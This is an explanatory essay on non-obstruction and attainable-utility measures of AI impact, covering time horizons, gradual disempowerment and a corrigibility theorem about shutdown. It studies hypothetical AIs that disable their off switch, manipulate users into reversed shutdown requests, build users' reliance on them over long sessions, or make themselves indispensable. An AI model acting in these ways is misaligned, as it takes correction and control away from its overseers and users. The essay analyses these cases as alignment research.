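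Attainable utility is an expected payoff, so it can follow the same rule. If nobody can tell whether apricots favour Alice or Bob, the breakfast does not change the expected payoff for either side's supporters. The measured impact therefore depends on who makes the prediction. An AI that understood the voter well enough to choose the breakfast for its effect would predict a large impact from the same apricots.

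### Is the world without the AI already spiky?

In Turner's drawings, the landscape with the AI off is fairly flat, but Collman thought it was more likely to be spiky. He expected people to become very good at optimising the world with or without any particular AI, and he thought the danger was that they would optimise for the wrong thing.

In his example, people accidentally build a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles, perhaps because somebody releases a powerful optimiser too early. People pursuing many different goals would cause the same accident. Someone who wants the hairstyles does very well, but people with similar goals do badly because they get the hairstyles too.

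Such a spike could form if people mistakenly believed that their true goal lay in some narrow group of goals, optimised for that group and neglected anything it did not require. They would later discover that their goal lay just outside it. Collman expected many such spikes, each affecting a small part of the landscape.

The no-loss rule would then protect the mistake. The table compares two AIs, with invented figures.

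| Goal | AI off | AI that makes the mistake permanent | AI that warns people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s hairstyles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| A varied culture | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A quiet life | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The AI that warns people fails because it lowers one figure from 1.0 to 0.8, while the other AI passes. Collman thought the AI that passes might have to act early and irreversibly, while people were still going to make their usual mistake, because they would act differently if they understood what was happening.

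Turner agreed that the rule would preserve any spikes that already existed within S, but he doubted that the off landscape would be very spiky. He relied on strategy-stealing, the idea that people with almost any goal can copy strategies that work for others, such as gathering money and influence, and use the results for their own purposes. He also wondered whether Collman had overlooked that each point on the landscape represents people trying their hardest to achieve a different goal. For Collman's graph to be right, people would have to build the same hairstyle utopia whatever they wanted, which Turner found an odd coincidence.

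Collman replied that this was what he meant, at least for some groups of goals. People can do their best and still fail catastrophically, so trying hard at different goals may lead to the same accident.

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, wrote that people might well optimise for the wrong goals, but he saw no reason why they would favour some goals over others. If every goal in S had its own spike, the landscape would be flat. He also noticed that Turner seemed to be imagining a world without AI, while Collman meant a world without this particular AI, where others might exist. Shimi found Collman's assumption more realistic if there are many powerful AIs.

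Collman answered that a flat landscape would require people's mistakes to set back every goal about equally, which he thought very unlikely. Removing all AI from the baseline would not be enough either, because improved and closely connected humans could become powerful optimisers. Collman thought that if Turner wanted an AI that beats a moderate, flat baseline, Turner should say so and not try to derive the baseline from an imagined world.

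Turner's point about separate goals is correct, but Collman's scenario is still possible because pol(P) includes human error, and the same error can defeat several goals. Neither man offered evidence of how common such errors would be. The small margin they agreed on covers only cases in which correcting the mistake does little harm. In the table, the warning leaves the hairstyle enthusiast 20% worse off, so the helpful AI would still fail.

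### Several AIs at once

In his exchange with Collman, Turner described a company that switches on a series of AIs, each maximising advertisement clicks. The first makes everyone's landscape slightly worse by steering the world towards clicks. By the time the company adds the latest one, things are bad with or without it. Somebody then launches a weak but helpful AI, which barely improves people's lives because the world is already moving in another direction and people's own efforts count for less. This AI still counts as non-obstructive.

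Suppose attainable utility was originally 0.6, has fallen to 0.3, and rises to 0.32 when the helpful AI is on. Comparing attainable utility with the AI on and off gives +0.02, which correctly measures the AI's effect but doesn't show how much people have lost. Turner therefore proposed comparing with an earlier period, such as the early twenty-first century. That comparison gives −0.28, which reflects the loss but would count it against the helpful AI, which caused none of it.

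AIs can also do great harm together even when each has an impact of exactly zero. Suppose two farming AIs draw water from a village well. The table gives the villagers' attainable utility for getting drinking water in two cases. In the first, either AI can drain the well alone, and in the second, the well can support one AI but not both.

| AIs running | Either AI drains the well | Only both together drain it |
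|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If either AI can drain the well alone and both are running, switching one off leaves the other able to drain it, so each AI has zero impact when measured against a baseline where the other stays on. If draining the well takes both AIs, each owner will also find no impact when testing their AI in a world without the other. The villagers lose 0.7 because of the pair in both cases, but only a comparison of the world with both AIs to the world with neither is certain to include that loss.

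Armstrong and Levinstein show that people could use this effect on purpose. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given the right horizontal and vertical coordinates. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another calculates the vertical, each assuming that the other is off. Under that assumption the laser will miss, so each AI predicts that its output will have little effect on the world, but the two coordinates together deflect the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

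The same authors warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large joint impact that nobody intended. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce, though they call this a patch rather than a general solution. Turner accepts that non-obstructive AIs may behave badly as a group.

Collman described a case in which non-obstruction would prevent one AI from undoing harm done by another. Suppose the baseline is a world in which no powerful optimiser ever exists, and a non-obstructive AI allows somebody to build a second AI, which serves a narrow group of goals and takes steps that people cannot reverse. If non-obstruction must hold at every later moment, the first AI then has to preserve the result or shut down, even if it could undo the damage, because undoing it would lower attainable utility for the goals that the second AI serves.

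## How the time horizon changes the result

The two farming AIs in the village might take ten years to drain the well. Someone who counted only the first year's drinking water would find that the villagers had lost nothing, while someone who counted thirty years of it would find a large loss. These two people could agree about everything else, including the villagers' skills and what the world would be like without the AIs, and differ only in their time horizon, which is how far ahead they count payoffs.

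### Three different times

The time horizon is easy to confuse with the comparison date and the pursuit period, which also affect the result. Suppose somebody activates a gardening AI on 1 March, and a man wants to grow apples. The comparison date is 1 March, when we compare how well he could do with the AI and without it. If we assume he works on his goal only until the end of the month, the pursuit period is one month. His trees will not bear fruit for about four years, so the same month of digging gives him an attainable utility (AU) for apples of zero with a time horizon of one year and a substantial AU with a horizon of twenty years.

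Turner suggested a limit of one year in his 2020 essay and one month in a comment below it, for much the same reason. The further ahead the calculation runs, the more its result depends on other AIs and on disasters unrelated to the AI in question. The one-year limit is meant to end the calculation before another powerful AI changes the world, and the one-month limit excludes the chance that something else soon wipes out humanity.

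The year seems to be a time horizon, over which payoffs are counted, and the month is a pursuit period, during which someone works toward the goal. Turner does not separate them, but they have different effects. Suppose an AI causes every medical school to close. Nobody can qualify as a doctor within a month, so the attainable utility (AU) for "become a doctor" is close to zero with or without the AI, and the measured impact is too. Counting payoffs for the next fifty years would not reveal the loss, because the imagined student still gives up after a month. A short pursuit period excludes unrelated disasters, but it also excludes every goal that takes longer than that period to achieve.

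Turner also wants non-obstruction to hold at later points, not only at activation. One reason is that the average over possible futures can be good even when one of them is bad. Another is that a comparison at activation with a one-year horizon covers only the first year. If the same comparison has to hold at every later date, one of the one-year windows will include the year in which the well runs dry.

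Later dates also matter for people who do not yet know what they want. In his dissertation, Turner describes a game in which an AI starts acting before it knows the human's goal, and the human communicates the goal later. An option that was open when the AI was activated is no use to this person if it has closed by the time they know they want it.

To compare outcomes in a later year, we have to choose a baseline for that year. Suppose that by the ninth year the well is too depleted to recover. If the baseline is the villagers switching the AIs off that morning, their attainable utility (AU) for drinking water is 0.1 either way, and the AIs pass. They fail when compared with a world in which nobody ever started them, because AU there is 0.8, and only this comparison includes the loss. Anyone who uses this stricter condition to decide whether to start the AIs has to predict AU in the ninth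 year.

### Deadlines and discount factors

There are two common ways to set a time horizon, both described in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). One is a fixed deadline, T. The calculation adds up the payoffs for T steps and ignores everything afterwards. The other is the discount factor γ, which never ignores a later payoff completely. With r₁ for the payoff in the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, the two totals are

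value with a deadline = r₁ + r₂ + ... + r_T

discounted value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

A discount factor γ has a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, because a payoff of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). The total is 10 at γ = 0.9, the same as ten undiscounted payoffs, and 250 at γ = 0.996.

Payoffs beyond the rough horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps of a steady payoff supply only 65% of the total. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of learning agents, defines the effective horizon more exactly as the number of steps needed to capture a chosen share of the available return. Capturing 95% of a steady payoff takes 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 748 steps at γ = 0.996.

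The time horizon depends on the length of a step as well as on γ. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of roughly five hours if each step is half an hour, as in the example of the woman and the lake, and roughly a decade if each step is a year.

A deadline counts the last day but not the day after, which can distort behaviour as well as the total. If a farmer's goal were to have as much grain as possible by the end of the third year, the best plan would include sowing no seed for the fourth. Most people who use a three-year deadline want to know how a farmer who intends to keep farming would be doing after three years, so they should predict that farmer's behaviour once and then read off the result at different dates.

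### An AI that helps for nine years

Suppose a novelist wants to write good books and writes one a year on her own. With an AI that drafts chapters, she writes two a year for three years. Then her skills lapse, she can no longer tell which drafts are worth keeping, and she writes one good book every two years. Compared with writing alone, the AI raises her output by one book a year at first and later lowers it by half a book a year.

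A different AI coaches her. The exercises take up so much time that she writes only half a book a year for the first three years, but after that she writes two a year. The table shows each AI's impact on her goal, in books, for different deadlines.

| Time horizon | Books without an AI | Impact of the drafting AI | Impact of the coaching AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 3 years | 3 | +3 | −1.5 |
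| 6 years | 6 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 9 years | 9 | 0 | +4.5 |
| 20 years | 20 | −5.5 | +15.5 |

With a three-year horizon, the drafting AI looks excellent and the coach counts as obstructive. Extending the horizon to twenty years reverses both judgements, even though neither AI has changed.

Discounting leads to the same kind of reversal. The drafting AI's three good years contribute 1 + γ + γ², and all the later years together contribute −0.5 × γ³/(1 − γ). The sum simplifies to

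impact = (1 − 1.5γ³) / (1 − γ)

The impact is zero when γ³ is two-thirds, or γ is about 0.874. The AI helps below that value and does harm above it. The impact is +1.16 at γ = 0.8, −0.94 at 0.9, and −5.72 at 0.95. The break-even discount factor corresponds to a horizon of roughly eight years, while the break-even deadline is nine, so a discount factor and a deadline with similar horizons can still give opposite results.

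*Decision-Theoretic Planning* also mentions that one can avoid choosing a horizon by using the average payoff per step over an endless future. The novelist averages one book a year without the drafting AI and half a book with it, so the impact is −0.5. But the three good years don't affect this average, because no finite number of years can.

The result can change sign more than once as γ increases. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simple agent chooses between two branches, one of which gives an immediate reward of 10. That branch is best when γ is very small or very large, and the other is best when γ is in between. An AI's impact can change in a similar way. Suppose an AI costs a shop £27,000 to set up in the first year, brings in an extra £75,000 in the second, and costs £50,000 in the third, when the shop has to replace staff it let go. In thousands of pounds,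 the discounted impact is −27 + 75γ − 50γ², which is positive only when γ is between 0.6 and 0.9.

For these reasons, anyone who measures an AI's impact should report it as a curve over many horizons. A single figure is hard to interpret without its horizon, and even with one it doesn't show whether the impact would change sign at a slightly longer horizon. When there are many goals, each has its own curve, and the no-loss rule is satisfied only at horizons where no curve is below zero.

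The curve is still a forecast. If the novelist's output settled at 0.8 books a year instead of 0.5, she would break even after eighteen years rather than nine. Seeing the curve at least lets a reader ask which assumption determines the break-even point.

A curve also helps to separate a temporary setback from a permanent one. Two AIs could cause the same loss by year ten, but one curve would then turn upwards while the other kept falling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about human influence over civilisation. It counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it.

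### What the AUP experiments found about γ

Turner and colleagues varied γ in experiments with the version of AUP that learns without a model of the world. When γ was low, the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving around. This is some evidence of how γ matters in practice, although the experiments concern an AI's own abilities rather than those of humans.

As a simplified example, suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on one particular square, and 0 otherwise. Moving one step closer lets the agent start collecting that reward one step sooner, which multiplies its attainable utility (AU) for the goal by 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. This doubles the AU at γ = 0.5 but raises it by only 0.4% at γ = 0.996. A crate stuck in a corner, however, stays stuck, so its effect doesn't fade as the horizon grows.

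A very short horizon would cause the same problem in a measure of human AU. If an assistant books someone on a long flight, their AU for almost every goal is low for the next twelve hours, but the flight hardly affects their AU over a year. With a one-day horizon, the measure would greatly overstate how much a travel assistant threatens human freedom.

In the Options world, where the agent must not push a crate into a corner, a γ of about 0.996 worked best. Performance got worse as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values. With a long horizon, an action's value depends on distant rewards, which the agent has to discover before it can estimate that value. The best γ therefore depended partly on what the agent could learn in the time available. It was also the best value for only one small world, and it doesn't show how far ahead to count payoffs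 for people.

### A long horizon that missed an effect two steps away

At γ = 0.996 the rough horizon is 250 steps, but AUP could still miss something that was about to happen. Turner and colleagues show this with an off switch. The agent will be shut down for good unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which it is not shut down. Their Q-values are

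Q(disable the switch now) = 1 / (1 − γ) = 250

Q(do nothing for one step) = γ / (1 − γ) = 249

The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1. If the method had compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, which is worth 0, the penalty would have been 250.

The penalty is so small because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent pursues the goal optimally after the first action. An agent whose goal is to stay on could do nothing for one step and disable the switch at the next, so waiting one step lowers the Q-value very little. If the agent also receives its reward of 1 during the step it waits, as the definition of the goal suggests, the two Q-values are equal and the penalty is zero.

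After scaling, with λ at 0.67, a penalty of 1 reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.003. The agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing its task, so it disables the switch. The version without a world model left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, which is too high for agents to reach their goals.

Letting time pass before making the comparison fixes this. The planning versions of AUP run two simulations to step nine, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. They then compare the auxiliary Q-values at the two end points. In the first simulation, the agent has disabled the switch and is still running, so its auxiliary Q-value is 250. In the second, it has been off for several steps and the value is zero. This difference makes the penalty large, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

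Krakovna and colleagues built runs of inaction into their own measures for the same reason. The length of a run determines how long the world develops before AU is measured, while γ separately determines how far ahead the agent looks from that point. In the small worlds, the length made little difference to the results as long as the relevant events had time to happen. If the switch had been due to act at step twelve, a run of nine steps would have ended while the agent in the do-nothing simulation still had time to save itself, and the penalty would again have been tiny.

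*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that in each simulation, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. An agent that jumps therefore cannot plan its landing, so a harmless jump can look like a bad fall. The paper suggests simulating what the agent would do next, for example by having it follow its current policy.

The human measure already works in roughly this way, since pol(P) covers everything the person would go on to do. The error with the off switch could still recur if somebody assumed that people will undo a loss simply because they can. Suppose an AI signs its users up to a service that gradually takes over their records, and anyone can cancel on the first of the month. The calculated loss is almost zero if everybody is assumed to cancel next month. If most people would put it off every month for ten years, the loss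 is large, and the prediction of their behaviour should include the delay.

### When human influence declines slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the strongest case for long horizons. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden takeover, as people and institutions hand over one function after another to AI systems that perform them better or more cheaply.

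One argument is that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Voting and consumer choice may survive, but a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what voters think. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to protect in the others, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion.

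Measuring over a short horizon could easily miss this, because the early years may be good. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who measured workers' AU for earning a living while wages were rising would correctly report a gain. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but its wage curve has the same shape as the novelist's curve.

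Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or become richer while their share of influence over the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Detecting relative disempowerment depends on the choice of goals as well as the horizon. AU for "live in a comfortable house" could rise for decades while AU for "get an unpopular law repealed" falls. If S contained only household goals, even a fifty-year horizon would not show the loss.

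Some of the harm may begin before an AI can do the job. According to the paper, firms and individuals are likely to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A student who gives up medicine for this reason will have a lower AU for treating patients in ten years, even if the expected AI never arrives.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that short horizons can themselves cause the decline. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work and, eventually, to challenge the results. The argument is theoretical, but there is a real danger in reviewing an AI every year with a one-year horizon, because reviewers could find each time that a little more delegation would help over the next twelve months.

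### Would anyone notice and push back?

Critics have questioned how bad this outcome would be and how likely it is. In a reply to Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett observed that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and most people do not think that was bad. In terms of AU, people can have a smaller share of influence and still be better able to achieve most of the goals they might have. The comparison is less reassuring if their ability to achieve those goals depends on influence they can no longer recover.

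Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expected economic power to become concentrated among some humans but did not expect humanity as a whole to lose it. If he is right, a single AU curve can't represent everyone, because a shareholder's AU could keep rising for decades after a worker's had started to fall. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the paper added that people who lose their savings can still earn wages if somebody needs their work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Two people with the same income this year can therefore have very different prospects over the next thirty years.

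Davidson also expected culture to partly correct itself. He argued that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who use it in ways that help them flourish. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar but broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, as well as leaving out organised opposition and conflict. He sees history as full of trends that branched or reversed, and expects the same of AI.

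This greatly affects the later years of a curve. Suppose the novelist notices after six years that her writing has deteriorated, retrains, and then writes one and a half books a year with the AI's help. The two forecasts are identical for the first six years, but by year twenty the impact is +8.5 books instead of −5.5.

Kulveit and colleagues had already addressed why people would not simply notice the decline and stop it. They argue that the pressures in each part of society reinforce those in the others, and that people who resist will lose out to competitors who do not. Jedlička's criticism shows that decline is not inevitable, but not that resistance would succeed. He expects serious social conflict, which would lower attainable utility for many goals while it lasted.

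How often people follow an AI's advice today is weak evidence about what they will be able to achieve in twenty years. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, such as a user coming away with a distorted picture of reality. It distinguishes this from the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, which it treats as more permanent, structural and pervasive. It also notes that deferring to an AI is not necessarily harmful.

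### Advice that people stop checking

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical model of how one person might slowly lose control. The AI in the model can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Some messages make the person more reliant, and reliance changes according to

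next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman measures the loss at any time as the value the person could have attained alone at the start, minus the value they can expect from that time on. This is close to comparing the AI off with the AI on at every date.

In the simplest example, a person can do a hard task worth 1 to them or an easy one worth 0. Alone, they do the hard task every round, but the AI advises the easy one. The AI receives approval for its messages, and receives more from a person who relies on it. A message that builds reliance immediately reduces the AI's approval by 0.1, but it raises the person's reliance, ε, from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round.

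Whether the AI gains by building reliance depends on how many rounds are left. With a γ of 0.95, the extra approval is worth about 0.097 in a fifteen-round session, so the AI does best by never building reliance. In a sixteen-round session it is worth about 0.102, which is enough to make building reliance the better policy. Tests in fifteen-round sessions would therefore not show that the same AI would build reliance in longer ones.

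If the relationship never ends and reliance does not fade, Oberman's formulas give a much worse result. The AI builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, and then stops. By then, the payoff the person can be sure of has fallen from 1 to 0.53 per round. A check at deployment would have found no reliance, and no single message would have looked dangerous. Oberman proves that a one-time check of this kind, which ignores how long the relationship will last, cannot guarantee any useful limit on the loss.

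Here γ describes the AI's patience, whereas earlier it described how far ahead an evaluator counts payoffs. Both matter because a patient AI has a reason to cause slow losses, which an evaluator with a short horizon will miss.

Oberman calls his account of reliance a deliberate caricature, and he offers no data from real users. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, which is often how good advice works. In the model, people's unaided skills also never lapse, so wiping the AI's memory fully restores their independence. The novelist would not recover so easily, because she has forgotten how to judge a draft.

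### Gains that arrive late

A long horizon is also needed to credit an AI for help whose benefits come later. Education, research and preventive medicine, like the novelist's coach, take resources now and bring benefits later. Designers who used a no-loss rule with a three-year horizon would have to reject the coach.

An experiment with artificial agents shows how abruptly discounting can remove the value of such an investment. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that places extra value on gathering information with one that plans only for reward. In two of the test environments, the agents needed several observations to work out their situation. There, the two agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9 and 0.95, but at γ = 0.99 the information-gathering agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in one environment and 22 points higher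 in the other. In a third environment, with only one way to gather information, discounting made almost no difference.

A short time horizon could also undervalue an AI that encourages people to find out more before they act. Over a few weeks, the AI only delays them. The benefit comes when they avoid a mistake years later, and heavy discounting would remove most of that benefit from the total.

Collman's estimate that a few thousand years of reflection would probably reduce people's AU by less than 2% requires an enormous time horizon. Suppose a goal yields value evenly over time, and people gain none of that value while they reflect. For 3,000 years of reflection to remove no more than 2% of the value, the horizon must be at least 150,000 years, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.999993 per year. With a γ of 0.99, or a horizon of roughly a century, the reflection would remove practically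 all of the goal's value. With Turner's horizon of one year, a single year of reflection would do the same.

Turner and Collman did not settle on a time horizon for their 2% margin, and the margin means little without one. A long reflection would barely reduce humanity's ability to fill the galaxy with flourishing civilisations, but a delay of thirty years could make it impossible for someone alive today to see their grandchildren grow up.

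### Growing uncertainty about the cause

A longer horizon includes more of an AI's effects, but it also makes them harder to separate from the effects of other events. After a year, it may be fairly clear which changes in a person's prospects came from the AI. After thirty years, other AIs, new laws and perhaps a war will have affected both the world with the AI and the imagined world without it.

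To include this uncertainty in the calculation, suppose that each year there is a probability h that some outside event makes the AI irrelevant, so that the person's prospects are the same from then on whether or not anyone activated it. The chance that the AI still makes a difference is then multiplied by 1 − h each year, so the expected impact is the same as it would be with a discount factor of 1 − h. For the novelist, the break-even γ of 0.874 corresponds to an h of about 12.6%. If she thinks the yearly chance of such an event is higher than that, she can expect to gain from using the drafting AI.

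This better justifies Turner's short horizon, since someone who expects another AI to transform the world soon should give little weight to effects after that. But it assumes that the outside event would erase the first AI's effects, and many events would make them worse. For example, if a cyberattack took the drafting AI offline permanently, the novelist would need the skills she had lost.

The same reasoning is dangerous when many companies use it at once. If a dozen developers each expect somebody else's AI to change everything within two years, each will count only two years of effects, and none will count a loss that their products together cause over twenty years.

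Repeated measurement can replace some of the forecasting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices. It suggests methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over many years. The novelist, for example, could write a chapter unaided every year and ask the same editor to judge it. A study of a whole population would also need people who do not use the AI, to show what the others might have achieved without it. Once almost everybody uses it, non-users will be hard to find and may be unusual in other ways.

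## What the measure says about shutting down an AI

People benefit from noticing that they can achieve less than before only if they can still do something about it, such as changing the AI or switching it off. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people do this. Turner's 2020 essay uses the word narrowly, to mean that people can correct the AI and the AI doesn't manipulate them.

Turner argues that corrigibility is a means to non-obstruction. An AI that accepts corrections can keep many goals achievable with a single policy, because people with different goals will correct it differently. In the dish game, if the AI is about to serve pancakes but lets the customer overrule it, the dog lover can still get dogs and the donut lover can still get donuts.

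Turner also treats corrigibility as relative to a set of goals. He thinks most of us would still call an AI corrigible if it accepted corrections from everyone except people who want as much torture as possible.

### Where the two properties come apart

A corrigible AI can still obstruct people. It might accept every correction but act so fast that nobody can issue one in time.

An AI can also be non-obstructive without being corrigible. It might hide where nobody can reach it, pay people back for the energy it uses and harm no one. Nobody could correct this AI, but people could achieve as much as they could without it.

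Shah replied that if an AI is slow enough, corrigibility usually benefits people as well as avoiding harm, because they can keep adjusting the AI until it helps them. He cited a mathematical model in which people who can correct a slow-moving AI have a strategy that guarantees they end up better off. Turner thought something like this was probably true, but that the exact conditions might depend on how intelligent the people are and which goals are in S.

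### A chatbot and its off switch

Michael Dennis suggested in a comment on Turner's essay that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt tested the idea mathematically, using the example of a future chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible. Half of its users value the conversation and half would rather stop. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. The user then asks it to continue or shut down, and the chatbot decides whether to comply.

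Without manipulation, users ask for what they want. Manipulation reverses the request, so users who want to stop ask to continue, and the others ask to stop. The user's payoff is 1 for a conversation they value, −1 for one they don't, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The table gives the payoffs for four possible policies.

| Chatbot's policy | User who values talking | User who would rather stop | Average |
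|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't manipulate, never stops | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of what the user asks | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third chatbot follows every instruction and gives the worst results, so obedience is not enough. Carey and Everitt define three conditions that are sufficient together. In their notation, H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means the AI has shut down. U is the person's payoff, and U with the subscript S=0 is the payoff if the AI shuts down at that point, whatever it has already done.

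**Obedience** means that the AI is certain to shut down when asked, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we set the request to "shut down" whatever the person would have asked for, so the condition also covers requests that nobody would make in practice. Any helpers the AI has created must stop too. Armstrong's corridor robot would be disobedient, because it sits still while a second robot it created carries on.

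**Vigilance** is a condition on the person. They must ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe,

E[U] < E[U_{S=0}]

The expectation uses the AI's actual policy, so people don't count as vigilant if the AI has lulled them into letting it do harm. Vigilant people may ask for a shutdown more often than necessary, and someone who always asks is vigilant no matter how little they know. The AI must ensure with probability 1 that people are vigilant.

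**Caution** means that shutting the AI down leaves the person with an expected payoff of at least zero, which the definition treats as neutral: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

An AI that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable", and the person's expected payoff is then at least zero. The proof relies on the vigilant person asking for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, and on the obedient AI complying. The expected payoff is therefore at least that of shutting down, which is zero or more because the AI is cautious. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes this as a guarantee that an obedient and cautious AI will not harm a vigilant overseer.

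These conditions permit some manipulation, so they don't quite amount to corrigibility in Turner's sense. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might still prefer to leave the AI running.

### The theorem

To define non-obstruction, Carey and Everitt ask what would happen if the person changed their mind. A change replaces the person's payoff function and, where necessary, the way they behave, much as Turner's pol(P) pairs each goal with a way of acting. The AI's policy stays the same. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of changes if, after every one of them,

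E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

An AI that does exactly as well as shutdown passes, so one that always shuts down at once is non-obstructive.

Some changes would defeat any AI. For example, a user's new interests might leave them too distracted to notice what the chatbot is doing. The theorem therefore covers only vigilance-preserving changes, after which the person is still vigilant in every circumstance where they were vigilant before.

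Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes.

The first case is an AI that is obedient and ensures vigilance. The person is still vigilant after the change, because the theorem covers only changes that leave the person vigilant. The AI is also still obedient. The payoff comes after the request and the shutdown, so changing it cannot affect them, and obedience already covers requests that the person did not previously make. The argument about the two groups of situations applies again, without the last step about caution, and gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

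Conversely, Carey and Everitt show that any AI that lacks either property would obstruct somebody. If vigilance can lapse, they imagine a person who suffers a huge loss whenever the AI carries on when the person should have stopped it. If the AI might ignore a request, they imagine a person who makes that request and suffers a huge loss when it is ignored. In both cases, if the loss is large enough, the person would have been better off had the AI shut down.

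For example, the chatbot that never stops has an average payoff of 0 with the original users, the same as shutting down, so it passes. If every user came to dislike the conversation and asked it to stop, the average would be −1.

This second half of the proof requires S to be a very broad set of goals, including some that perhaps nobody has. The AI that hides and harms no one is disobedient, so by the theorem it must obstruct some possible person, such as one who cares intensely about being obeyed. Turner can still call it non-obstructive if S leaves out such goals. The theorem therefore supports Dennis's suggestion only if S includes every goal that a vigilance-preserving change could produce, and obedience may be unnecessary if S is narrower.

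### Guessing correctly and disobeying

The fourth chatbot manipulates its users, which reverses their requests, and then does the opposite of what they ask, so each user gets what they originally wanted. Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This kind of AI needs less supervision, and on the original payoffs the fourth chatbot does as well as the obedient one.

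Now suppose that users stop caring about the conversation and want only to be obeyed. Obedience is worth 1 and disobedience −1, to match the result in the paper. The users' requests stay the same.

| User's original preference | Request after manipulation | What the chatbot does | Payoff | Payoff if somebody pulls the plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather stop | Continue | Stops | −1 | −1 |
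| Values talking | Stop | Continues | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | | −1 | 0 |

The average is −1 under the chatbot's own policy and 0 if somebody shuts it down, so the chatbot obstructs these users. The change preserves vigilance because the only users who would gain from a shutdown are already asking for one. The obedient chatbot would score 1 with the same users.

An AI that predicts people's preferences perfectly can therefore still leave them without control over it. But Carey and Everitt also prove that if an AI is uncertain enough about what the person wants, is cautious, can reliably shut itself down and doesn't always do so, it can be shutdown aligned only by letting the person make an informed request and then following it.

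### An AI that people cannot afford to switch off

An AI can be non-obstructive in this formal sense by making itself indispensable, because Theorem 14 does not require caution. If shutting the AI down would be disastrous, a vigilant person will not ask it to shut down, so it never has to disobey.

Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of its electricity grid. The table shows four scenarios, with invented figures for the residents' attainable utility for keeping their homes warm.

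| What the AI does | Never switched on | Left running | Shut down now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the manual controls and runs the grid badly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Damages the grid before anyone can react, then obeys | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Runs the grid well while the engineers forget how | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Runs the grid well and keeps the engineers in practice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Leaving the AI running is at least as good as shutting it down in every row, so all four AIs pass the comparison in Theorem 14. Turner instead compares running the AI with never switching it on, and the first two AIs fail that comparison by 0.2 and 0.4. The second is the fast AI he used to show corrigibility is not enough. Theorem 14 doesn't capture this AI's damage because the damage comes before the request and so lowers both sides of the inequality.

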